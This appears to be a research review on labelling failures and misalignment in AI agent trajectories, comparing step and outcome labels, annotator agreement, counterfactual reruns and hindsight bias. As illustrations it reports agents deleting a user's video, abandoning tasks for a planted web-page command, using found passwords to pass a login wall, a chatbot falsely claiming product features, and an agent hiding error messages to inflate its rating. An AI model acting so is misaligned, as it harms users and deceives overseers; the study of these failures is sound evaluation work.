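Annotators cannot verify any of these labels from the log alone, because it records only one course of events. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators have no guaranteed correct action to replace the mistake and no way to regenerate the rest of the trajectory. Annotators have to imagine both, along with the responses of any websites or programs involved. If an agent opens the wrong page at step 5 and gives a wrong answer at step 20, the page may have caused the failure, or the agent might have misread the right page too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, conclude that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something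 that merely occurred alongside it. Two annotators who both choose step 5 may have made the same guess, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is correct.

### One agent and one step for every failure

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When, with 184 failed trajectories on questions that require web searches, files and calculations. They divided the trajectories equally among three experts on AI agents. For each trajectory, the expert named the agent and step responsible for the failure, gave the reason, and noted any doubt about the answer.

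The guideline required annotators to name one agent and one step in every case, even when no agent made an obvious mistake. If several agents made mistakes, annotators chose the one whose mistake was most serious. After choosing an agent, they marked its first mistake.

These rules can produce labels that don't fit the definition. Suppose a search agent makes a harmless typing error at step 4 and misreads the crucial page at step 20. An annotator would choose the search agent because of step 20 but then mark step 4. Correcting the typing error would not have saved the task if the agent still misread the page.

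The experts marked between 15 and 30 percent of their own labels as uncertain. They voted on one another's uncertain cases and then discussed them until all three agreed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average disagreement of about 20 percent before discussion. That figure covers only the cases marked uncertain. The study has no agreement rate for the whole dataset, because only one expert labeled each trajectory in the first round. The experts reviewed one another's work at the end, but an error that the first annotator felt sure about could survive if the reviewer found the explanation convincing.

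The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per trajectory. If an agent failed to find something on a website, the expert had to visit the site to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

### A second look at 29 cases

Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the longer Who&When cases and judged the reference label uncertain in 14 of them. They had excluded a thirtieth case because its question had two reasonable readings. They found three sources of uncertainty, which overlap:

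- In nine cases, the system made several attempts within one trajectory, and each attempt could have its own decisive error.
- In five cases, two agents shared the responsibility.
- In seven cases, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

One case shows the first two problems together. The system made four attempts over 93 steps to find a picture in a NASA archive. The reference label is step 32, where the browsing agent failed to scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed. But the system then made a new plan and tried the archive's calendar. The orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. An annotator could reasonably blame the first attempt, the orchestrator's impossible instruction or the browsing agent's response to it.

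In five of the 15 cases with more certain labels, the labelled step is one where the model provider's content filter returned an error. Annotators can easily agree about a visible technical fault without weighing one agent's decision against another's, so these five cases are not evidence of good judgement.

Ma and colleagues also compared the labels with answers from AI models. GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53 percent of the more certain cases but only 7 percent of the uncertain ones. This fits their view that the uncertain labels are less reliable, although those cases may also be harder. Ma and colleagues were presenting a rival method that does not rely on such labels, so another team might have counted fewer than 14. The proportion can't be applied to all of Who&When, because about two-thirds of its trajectories have at most ten steps and leave less room for repeated attempts.

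### How often annotators choose the same step

Chen and colleagues report a measure of annotator agreement, which Who&When lacks. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed trajectories from two multi-agent systems and a coding agent. Three annotators experienced in building such systems judged which component and which step caused the failure. In the first round, before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent or component and 0.64 for the step.

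With dozens of steps to choose from, people seldom agree by chance. If Chen and colleagues treated all mismatches as equally serious, an alpha of 0.64 therefore means that annotators chose the same step about two-thirds of the time. That alpha is just below the content analysts' minimum of 0.667. The precision of both figures is unclear because Chen and colleagues say they divided the trajectories evenly among the annotators but don't say how many trajectories received more than one independent label.

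Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone. For example, an agent that ignores a warning may produce the same output as one that never received it. Their annotators saw the instructions and messages each agent received as well as its output.

Three other benchmarks from 2026 report higher agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators looked for the critical error after AI models had suggested candidates. *CUADebug* briefed its annotators on the difference between the first causal mistake and its later symptoms. In *TrajAudit*, two annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in coding agents' work.

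| Study | Type of task | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Conversational tasks | κ 0.91 |
| *CUADebug* | Computer use | 85.8% raw agreement |
| *TrajAudit* | Coding | κ 0.78 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Longer tasks with more code | κ 0.674 |
| Chen and colleagues | Questions and coding | α 0.64 |

The second *TRAJDEBUG* figure is too high for ordinary cases because it covers only the 86 trajectories on which at least two of the three annotators agreed. Telling annotators to choose the earliest error can make them agree without making them right about the cause. Two people who notice the same early error will both mark it, even if correcting it would not have changed the result.

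### When experts may mark any number of steps

All of these studies asked for one responsible step per trajectory. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement hides some disagreement. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, the researchers recruited three freelance experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI. Candidates had to explain in an interview how they would approach the task, then label several test trajectories to the researchers' satisfaction.

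The three experts independently labelled every step of 289 trajectories as failure-inducing or not. For each failure-inducing step, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance about which strategy to treat as correct. The work took each expert about 115 hours.

| Who marked the step as failure-inducing | Share of marked steps |
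|---|---|
| All three experts | 16.2% |
| Two experts | 27.8% |
| One expert | 56.1% |

The shares add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding, so they leave out the steps that nobody marked. The paper also reports that pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases, with one marking a step and the other not. This appears to be a share of the marked steps rather than of everything the agents did, since the figures in the table imply an average of 56 percent when only marked steps are counted.

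The table also shows that when one expert marked a step, each of the other two had also marked it only about 48 percent of the time, on average. This puts Fleiss's kappa below 0.48, whatever the share of faulty steps.

In and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate, because agents with different skills can often reach the same goal by several valid routes. Experts judge whether a step led to failure by comparing it with what a good system would have done, and they can reasonably have different routes in mind. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts a plan that starts with writing code. They place the failure at different steps, and each is right given the strategy they consider correct. A benchmark with a single reference label would count one of them as wrong.

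The argument is convincing for cases like this one, but it may not explain all of the disagreement. A step may also get only one mark because one expert has a stricter standard than the others or notices a mistake that they overlook. The experts' written explanations could help separate these causes, but the counts of marks cannot. In and colleagues add that AI models also name different steps when asked repeatedly, and see this as further evidence that several answers are possible. That evidence is weak, because they used a setting that makes models vary their answers, and models can vary even when a question has only one right answer.

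### Editing the step and running the task again

Ma and colleagues' method, also called DoVer, treats the choice of a step as a hypothesis to test. It works as follows:

1. A language model divides the failed trajectory into attempts, starting a new one whenever the system makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model proposes a faulty step and an explanation.
3. The model writes a correction, either to the plan or to the orchestrator's instructions to another agent.
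4. The software restores the system to its state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times, because the agents may behave differently each time.

Ma and colleagues consider the hypothesis validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and refuted if the agents follow the correction but make little or no further progress in at least two runs. Partial validation requires clear progress towards the answer. All other results are inconclusive, usually because the agents did not carry out the correction.

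| Tasks | Attempts edited | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In Ma and colleagues' main result, 18 to 28 percent of runs of edited attempts succeeded. They summarise this as repairing 18 to 28 percent of failures, but they edited two to four attempts per task on average, so the share of tasks with at least one successful repair could be higher. On mathematical problems with a different multi-agent system, 49 percent of runs succeeded.

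The NASA archive task is one of the successes. Ma and colleagues ran it again from the start because the published logs lacked the information needed to restore the system. The browsing agent again scrolled aimlessly, so DoVer replaced the scrolling with a keyword search limited to the right dates, and the agents then found the answer. This is some evidence that the first attempt contained a decisive error, but it does not rule out decisive errors in later attempts.

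These results cannot be used as an error rate for human labels, because a language model proposed the steps. *TrajAudit* comes closer to testing human judgement. Its annotators wrote a correction for the step they had labelled, without looking at the reference solution, and then let the agent continue from there. According to the paper, the results are evidence that the labelled steps lie on a causal path to failure, but not proof that any one step was the only cause.

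### What a failed repair does not show

A step may still have caused the failure even if repairing it doesn't help, because the agents may have been unable to carry out the correction. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, the browsing agent had to find a link at the bottom of an article. DoVer instructed it to go straight to the end of the page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved this task and two others that had been inconclusive.

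The correction itself can also be flawed. In a task about train times, the model that proposed which step was at fault thought the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. The correction told the agent to open the file again, which it did, and the task still failed. Ma and colleagues reasonably rejected the model's explanation, but the result doesn't show whether a better instruction at the same step would have worked.

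A later mistake can also hide the effect of a good correction. If one agent reserves a flight for the wrong day and another books a hotel in the wrong city, correcting only one booking still leaves the user with a useless trip. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes searching for pairs of corrections by different agents as well as single corrections. Annotators have no good answer for such failures if the guideline requires them to name one step.

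### What a successful repair does not show

A task may succeed after a correction by chance. All 57 of the Who&When tasks that Ma and colleagues used had failed in the original dataset, but five succeeded when the researchers ran them again without any correction. DoVer's corrections also come from a model that has access to the right answer, so a correction might steer the agents towards that answer even if the original step was sound.

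Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to control for luck. They restore the task to the point before a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. As the placebo, they repeat this with the agent's original action, then subtract the placebo success rate from the corrected one. If four of five corrected runs succeed and one of five placebo runs does, the correction scores 60 points. They also restrict what a correction can contain, so that the model proposing it can't pass a whole plan to the agent.

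Canale and Soulis used 62 failures in a simulated back office for an online shop, where the agent handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The placebo runs succeeded 3.5 percent of the time on average, but the researchers had kept only failures with a placebo success rate of 20 percent or less. The best of 13 AI models scored 51.3 points at choosing and correcting a step. Researchers could score human labels the same way.

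Even when a repair beats the placebo, the step it corrects may not be the only cause. Ma and colleagues found that different corrections could each make the same task succeed, and Canale and Soulis note that a repair can work without correcting the earliest cause. In the example of the invented fact, correcting either the first agent or the fact-checker would make the task succeed. This partly supports In and colleagues' argument. Two annotators who choose different steps can both be right, and rerunning the task with each correction is one way to check.

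### Whether the rerun matches the original

A fair test requires the restored system to match the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored saved copies of 24 situations and continued from each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies of the same situation always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures, and restoring that position removed the differences.

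The final result was the same in every run, so these differences might not have changed a judgment about the cause. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test a language model, which could react to an unexpected tool failure by taking different steps.

Researchers must also restore the agent's environment to the right moment. If an agent has deleted a file, removing the deletion from its message history does not bring the file back. The agent would then continue from a history that doesn't match the files on the computer.

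Some tasks are difficult to rerun. *CausalFlow* (2026) could execute corrected programs and calculations, but for web browsing it used a language model to predict whether a correction would have worked. The web browsing results therefore depend on a model's untested judgement instead of an annotator's.

Rerunning also requires a way to recognise success. When a question has a known answer, a program can compare the agent's answer with it. In the old-branches case, a rerun could show that a narrower command would have left the remote branches in place, but not whether the user wanted to keep them.

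## Step labels and outcome labels compared on the same tasks

An agent can finish a task while doing something the user would object to, or behave well throughout and still fail. Whether annotators call such a run misaligned depends on whether they judge its steps or its result. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Acceptable outcome | Unacceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **All steps acceptable** | The agent saves a video's subtitles as a separate file and leaves the video alone. | The agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login it doesn't have, and it reports this to the user. |
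| **One step unacceptable** | The agent saves the subtitles and then deletes the video. | The agent obeys a command planted in a web page and abandons the user's task. |

Step labels and outcome labels agree when the agent leaves the video alone or obeys the planted command. They can conflict in the cases of the deleted video and the missing login.

### The deleted video

In the subtitle case from Ning and colleagues, the user had downloaded the video to practise listening. The agent took five steps: it opened a terminal, went to the folder, extracted the subtitles, confirmed that the subtitle file existed and read it. The original run ended there, and the researchers later added the deletion.

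A step annotator would mark the first five actions as aligned and the deletion as misaligned, since the user needed the video for listening practice. An outcome annotator's verdict would depend on the guideline:

- A program that only looks for the subtitle file would pass the run.
- Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, asked experts about success and side effects separately, so an expert could record a success with a side effect.
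- Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had annotators judge success first, then rate how well each successful run kept to the user's intent. The lowest rating is for lasting harm in a task that otherwise succeeded, such as deleting mail that the agent was only supposed to read.
- Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that users would not forgive unrequested side effects, so the run would fail.

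Outcome annotators can therefore catch the deletion, but only if they look beyond the file the user requested. The original run may not have been a full success either. The user also wanted the subtitles removed from the video, and none of the steps Ning and colleagues list does this. Anyone who opened the video to check would have marked the original run as a failure and noticed the deletion in the altered one.

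Ratings collected by Sun and colleagues suggest that about 14 percent of successful runs include an unwanted step, though nearly all of these steps were trivial. Of 440 successful runs, 59 contained one or two minor actions outside the user's intent, such as clicking on an advertisement or briefly putting an item in a shopping cart, and one more did lasting harm.

### The missing login

Rosset and colleagues use the shopping example to explain why they collect a process label, for how well the agent acted over the whole trajectory, as well as an outcome label. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall gets full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the product isn't in the user's cart. The same applies to sold-out items, closed businesses and CAPTCHAs. Agents do lose process credit for avoidable mistakes, including giving up after one failed attempt.

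This distinction requires judgement. If the shop also offered guest checkout, one annotator might say the login wall blocked the agent, and another might say the agent gave up too soon.

Runs of this kind seem to be common. Rosset and colleagues built an automatic verifier and applied it to two agents on three benchmarks. The share of runs with an acceptable process exceeded the share with an acceptable outcome by 8 to 24 percentage points, so at least that many runs combined a good process with a failed outcome. Not all of these runs met an outside obstacle, because a run could lose up to a fifth of its points and still pass on process. Such runs should be rarer in Sun and colleagues' dataset. Their guideline also counts a blocked run as a failure, "even if the agent behaved logically", but they discarded persistently blocked runs before annotation.

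An agent can also fail through an honest mistake. In another of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user wanted the net worth of whichever member of two bands had the longest surname, and the agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The outcome is a failure, and the agent loses process points for picking the wrong person, but not again for looking up that person's net worth. Every step is still aligned under Ning and colleagues' definition, however. A faulty step can also lead to a correct answer, as in some ProcessBench solutions.

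### Harm that builds up

Ning and colleagues tell annotators to judge whether the current action is misaligned in the context of the trajectory, not whether the trajectory as a whole is misaligned. They acknowledge that some actions look harmless in isolation but become unjustifiable when an agent repeats or combines them. Their guardrail keeps a running summary of earlier steps partly for this reason, but they leave a fuller treatment of the problem to future work.

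In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent had to update three projects from notes on the user's computer. The agent tried to type a command, but nothing reached the terminal. It treated the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it reached its action limit. Ning and colleagues' guideline counts waiting as aligned, so an annotator could pass all 96 steps even though the run was useless.

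The only harm in that case was wasted time, but the same pattern can be more serious. Suppose a user asks an agent to get an answer from a colleague, and it sends twelve reminders in one afternoon. Any one of them would be fine alone, but together they are harassment. One annotator might flag every reminder from the fourth onwards, and another every reminder from the seventh. They would disagree about three steps but agree that the agent had behaved badly. An outcome annotator might pass the run because the colleague eventually replied.

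An early mistake can also go undetected. Hu and colleagues studied 619 failed runs averaging about 60 steps. Misread screens, bad plans and premature stopping went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60 percent of these mistakes became apparent only at the end. An annotator who sees only part of the trajectory would have trouble recognising such a mistake when it happens, whereas an outcome annotator sees the result.

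### Agreement on process and on outcome

Rosset and colleagues collected outcome and process verdicts on the same runs to find out which kind people give more consistently. Part of their dataset, CUAVerifierBench, consists of 106 attempts at web tasks by a small agent, each judged by at least two outside annotators. The annotators first practised on ten runs with known labels. For each run they then judged, they read the task, the trajectory and a list of criteria, said whether the outcome and the process were successful, and scored the process.

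That score is the points earned divided by the points available. It is not a step label, because the points are attached to parts of the task rather than to single actions. In one example, a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent earns 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights exist, and 1 of 4 for reporting the price of the seat, so its score is 10/13, or 0.77. Rosset and colleagues treat 0.8 and above as a success, so this process fails, but with one more point it would score 0.85 and pass.

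The table covers the 103 runs for which they compared two annotators. I have converted the percentages into numbers of runs.

| What annotators judged | Runs on which they disagreed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, success or failure | 21 | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process, success or failure | 28 | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process score, cut at 0.8 | 32 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

After annotators saw an automatic verdict, kappa was 0.53 for outcome and 0.40 for the direct process question.

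Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective than judging outcome. Base rates don't explain the difference, since chance agreement works out to about 0.5 in each row. The 0.8 cutoff explains some of it. Two annotators who give 0.79 and 0.81 count as disagreeing, while two who give 0.10 and 0.75 count as agreeing. Scores differed by 0.21 on average, so many pairs could have fallen on opposite sides of the cutoff.

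The direct question about process gives a rough measure of the cutoff's effect. Kappa for outcome is 0.21 higher than for the cut score but only 0.12 higher than for the direct question, so the cutoff accounts for perhaps 0.09, a little under half of the gap. Each annotator answering the direct question still has to decide how many slips a successful process may contain, so some of the remaining 0.12 could come from different standards rather than different readings of what the agent did.

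The sample is also small. The difference between 0.57 and 0.45 amounts to seven runs, and each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance. However, the annotators shared a list of criteria that divided the task into parts, which should have helped them agree about the process.

AI judges also seem to assess success more reliably than adherence to the user's intent. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the best judges were right about success in nearly 90 percent of runs. When they rated how well a successful run kept to the user's intent, the best scored 58.7 percent on a measure where giving every run the same rating would earn 50. Sun and colleagues suggest that the record of a run shows wasted steps more clearly than whether an action served the instruction. They report human agreement only for success, so people may not have the same difficulty.

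Agreement on single steps could be higher or lower than on the process as a whole. A step annotator can often point to one visible action, such as a deletion, without weighing it against everything the agent did well. But a long trajectory gives that annotator many more chances to make a mistake.

### Outcome agreement in other studies

Agreement on outcomes varies more between studies than it does between outcome and process in CUAVerifierBench.

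| Study | What annotators judged | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whether the run met every item on a checklist | 89.2% to 98.6% | κ 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Lù and colleagues | Whether the run succeeded | 89.3% | Not reported; probably about 0.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the run succeeded | 83.3% | α reported as 0.797; at most 0.67 by the usual formula |
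| Rosset and colleagues | Whether a reasonable user would consider the task done | 79.6% | κ 0.57 |

Hu and colleagues probably got the highest agreement because their annotators made several narrow judgements on a checklist instead of one broad one. A run succeeded only if it passed every item. The agreement figures come from a 30 percent sample of runs by three of the six agents. The annotators also marked the step where each failed run went wrong, but the agreement figures don't cover that label.

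Six experts labelled 1,302 runs for Lù and colleagues. A second expert checked only GPT-4o's runs on one of the five benchmarks. About 27 percent of all runs succeeded. If the success rate was the same for the runs with two annotators, the annotators' 89.3 percent agreement on success corresponds to a kappa of about 0.73.

Rosset and colleagues later reviewed 30 finished runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful, and disputed 8 of them. In one, the agent had to find which item on a page had a desktop screenshot as its picture, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. The 27 percent that Rosset and colleagues report as a false positive rate is the share of success labels their reviewer rejected, not the share of failed runs that the experts had labelled successful. One person did the review, using a different guideline from the experts', and with only 30 runs the true share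 could be anywhere from about 14 to 44 percent.

The dispute is compatible with high agreement between the original annotators. If the same share of all 312 finished successes were wrong, about 83 of the 1,302 labels, or 6 percent, would be wrong. Most runs were failures, so doubtful successes have little effect on overall agreement. They matter much more to a developer who trains an agent only on successful runs, because about a quarter of the training examples would be doubtful.

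Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,128 runs. All three agreed on 75 percent of the runs, so the average pair agreed on 83.3 percent. With only two possible labels, chance agreement is at least 50 percent, so the ordinary alpha can't exceed about 0.67. Sun and colleagues describe their figure of 0.797 as "calibrated", and it isn't directly comparable with the alphas and kappas of other studies.

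Two senior reviewers examined the runs that annotators had disagreed on, and the team discarded 109 runs with quality problems. When reviewers went back over 373 candidates for a set of especially hard cases, they still found 18 with the wrong success or failure label.

These results don't show that outcome labels are generally more reliable than step labels. Ning and colleagues' kappa of 0.84 for single steps is higher than most of the outcome figures, although their misaligned steps were unusually easy to recognise. The guideline and the choice of runs appear to affect agreement at least as much as whether annotators judge steps or outcomes.

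Outcome guidelines also require assumptions about the user. Rosset and colleagues tell annotators to focus on the user's main purpose. If the user wants a restaurant table and names one booking site, a booking through another site may be fine. Most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6. Such rules help annotators agree, but a particular user might have a good reason for naming the site.

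### Turning step labels into a verdict on the run

A developer who has step labels may still need one verdict for the whole run, for example to decide whether to train on it. An obvious rule is to call the run misaligned if the annotator flags any step. But even a careful annotator sometimes flags an acceptable step, and these errors add up. If the chance of a false flag is f on each of n acceptable steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

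1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a 5 percent false-flag rate, an annotator would flag 54 percent of clean 15-step runs.

| False flags per acceptable step | Clean 15-step runs flagged | Clean 60-step runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 6% |

An annotator with the 4 percent error rate implied by Ning and colleagues' agreement figures would wrongly flag 46 percent of clean 15-step runs.

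The problem is worse when misalignment is rare. Suppose that one in ten 15-step runs contains a single misaligned step, and that the annotator catches such steps 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The annotator would flag 57 percent of all runs, and only about one in six of the flagged runs would contain a misaligned step. Lù and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked the AI model GPT-4o mini to look for side effects. The experts had recorded a side effect in only about 7 percent of the runs that the model flagged.

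Real errors are seldom fully independent. An annotator who misunderstands the instruction may wrongly flag five steps in one run and none in the next four. When false flags cluster like this, the same number of them affects fewer clean runs. In the extreme case, where an annotator wrongly flags either every step of a run or none, a 5 percent error rate per step would also be 5 percent per run. The 54 percent figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction.

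Several changes to the procedure would reduce false alarms:

- **A majority vote among three annotators.** If each has a 5 percent false-flag rate and they make their mistakes independently, the vote lowers the rate to 0.7 percent per step. It would flag about 10 percent of clean 15-step runs. The vote helps much less if the annotators misread the request in the same way.
- **A second annotator who must confirm each flag.** With independent errors, the share of clean runs flagged falls to about 4 percent. But if each annotator catches 80 percent of misaligned steps, only 64 percent survive both checks.
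- **A minimum of two flagged steps.** This lowers the share to about 17 percent, but it would excuse an agent whose only misaligned step was deleting the video.

Averaging, like requiring two flags, can let a run pass despite one unacceptable action. In the subtitle case, five of the six actions were acceptable, so the average is 0.83 and the run would pass with a cutoff of 0.8. Rosset and colleagues partly avoid this by taking off more points for more serious side effects, but annotators then have to agree on how serious each one is. A developer could instead keep severe, irreversible actions out of the average and fail the run if any one of them is confirmed.

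### Choosing what to label

Outcome labels suit developers who want to know how often an agent gives users what they asked for. They allow for unexpected routes to the goal, and annotators don't have to decide whether each detour was reasonable. They are less useful for training an agent to respect limits. If only outcomes count, an agent that stops at a login wall gets no credit, while one that gets past it with a password found in the user's files gets full credit.

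Step labels would separate those two agents and show which action to correct. They are also the natural reference for a monitor that must stop an action before it runs, since an outcome label is available only after the video is gone. Their main drawbacks are that they can flag acceptable steps and miss harm that no single step causes on its own.

Outcome labels may save less work than expected, because a careful outcome annotator also has to read the whole trajectory. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours on 1,128 runs, or 43 minutes per run, a total that covers three annotators and later reviews. The experts who labelled every step for In and colleagues each took about 24 minutes per trajectory. The tasks differed, so these figures don't show which method is faster, but they suggest that reading the record takes much of the time in both.

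It therefore makes sense for annotators who have read a trajectory to record the outcome, any side effects and any misaligned steps separately. Conflicts between the labels show where to look again. A successful run with a flagged step contains either a false flag or a harm that the outcome annotator missed. A failed run with no flagged step may have failed because of an outside obstacle, an honest mistake or gradual drift.

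A developer who can't afford step labels for every run could label a random sample of successful runs as well as failures, which would give annotators a chance to find cases like the deleted video. If the outcome check looked only for the subtitle file, those cases would pass, and labeling only failures would exclude them.

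## How the information shown to annotators changes their labels

An annotator who knows that the user's video was later deleted may judge the agent's earlier steps differently from one who has seen only the steps before the deletion. Datasets vary in how much later information they show annotators. Ning and colleagues showed the screen after each action, Fan and colleagues supplied official solutions, and Lightman and colleagues gave the correct final answer. Annotators may also see the agent's own explanation or another judge's verdict. Any of this information can change the label an annotator gives the same step.

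### Knowing how things turned out

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred, and for three of these groups that sentence was false.

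In an experiment by Fischhoff, students who read that the British had won a conflict gave that outcome an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 34 percent among students who read no ending. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the ending also changed which facts students considered important. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

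Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful attempt from 2021 with 890 participants and failed ones from 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, but less dependable than the result of 24 out of 24 suggests.

Knowing the outcome of a decision can also affect how people judge it, even when they and the decision-maker both know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the students were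 instructed to judge the thinking behind the decision.

Across 140 matched pairs of cases, the students rated the successful case higher in 44 percent of pairs, the failed case higher in 9 percent, and both the same in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered replication with 692 people, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) again found that outcomes affect such ratings.

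Suppose two annotators read the record of the agent that deleted the remote branches. One learns that a colleague lost a week's work, and the other learns that nobody noticed the deletion. Both records show the same instruction, the same command and the same information available to the agent, so the two labels on its decision should match. Hindsight bias would make the loss seem more foreseeable to the first annotator. Outcome bias would make the decision seem worse to that annotator even if both agreed on how foreseeable the loss was.

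Knowing how a task ended could easily change an annotator's label. In Fischhoff's experiment, telling people that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If the same held for agent steps, an annotator who would have put the chance of harm at 30 percent would put it at 46 percent after learning that harm occurred. Under a guideline that flags steps above 40 percent, the label would change from "aligned" to "misaligned". Annotators who all see the same ending would shift in the same direction, so agreement could rise while the labels became less accurate. Judging by both sets of experiments, telling annotators to ignore the ending probably wouldn't be enough. It is safer to hide the ending until they have recorded a label.

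### When later information helps

Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence, as Baron and Hershey point out. They can help show what the decision-maker knew. If an agent read a page that the annotator has not seen, a good result is some evidence that the page supported the agent's choice. With enough similar cases, outcomes also show how often a kind of decision goes wrong. For example, the results of a hundred branch deletions are much better evidence of the risk than a single lost branch.

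Later information can also correct a false impression that the AI system created. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback given either straight after a conversation or after a simulated purchase. A language model played the customers and gave the feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training, but the chatbot's real usefulness fell below zero, the score for buying nothing. In one example, it told a customer who required 8K resolution that two products had it, although neither did. The chatbot trained on feedback after the simulated purchase admitted that neither product had 8K resolution, and its usefulness became positive.

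Liang and colleagues also report that chatbots trained with hindsight served people better, though this doesn't show whether people's own labels improve when they see consequences. Their results do not conflict with outcome bias, because later information should improve some step labels and distort others. It should improve a label when it corrects a mistake about something that was already true during the conversation, as when a customer discovers that a television lacks 8K resolution. It should distort a label when it reveals only the outcome of a known risk, as when a patient dies after a physician accurately stated an 8 percent risk.

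### When annotators see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when developers train an AI system on feedback from people who cannot see everything it did. Let s be the full sequence of events and o the part that the annotator observes. The annotator forms a belief, B, about which sequences could lie behind o, and judges the behaviour by their average value:

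G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

G is the true value of a sequence, and the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the annotator considers possible. Training rewards behaviour with a high G_obs, but that behaviour may have a lower G than some alternative.

In their example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The installation works 75 percent of the time. A success is worth 4 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. When the log contains no message, the annotator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it never tried. The annotator therefore values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0, or −1.

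| What the agent does | Log after a failure or no attempt | True average value | Value as the annotator judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | Error message | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Installs with errors suppressed | Empty | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Skips the installation | Empty | 0 | −1.00 |

Normal logging is best for the user, but the annotator favours suppressing errors. The annotator would favour normal logging only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 80 percent.

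Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the annotator overestimate it more. An overly sceptical annotator creates the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to prove that it did the work. For example, it might fill the log with unwanted details because the annotator would otherwise assume it did nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these problems occurs whenever such feedback selects a suboptimal agent over an optimal one.

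Training that accounts for the annotator's limited view helps only in some cases. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so feedback on the log cannot be used to learn how much the user minds the suppression. In four small simulations where ordinary training had failed, a method that accounted for the annotator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, though in one of those it did so by luck.

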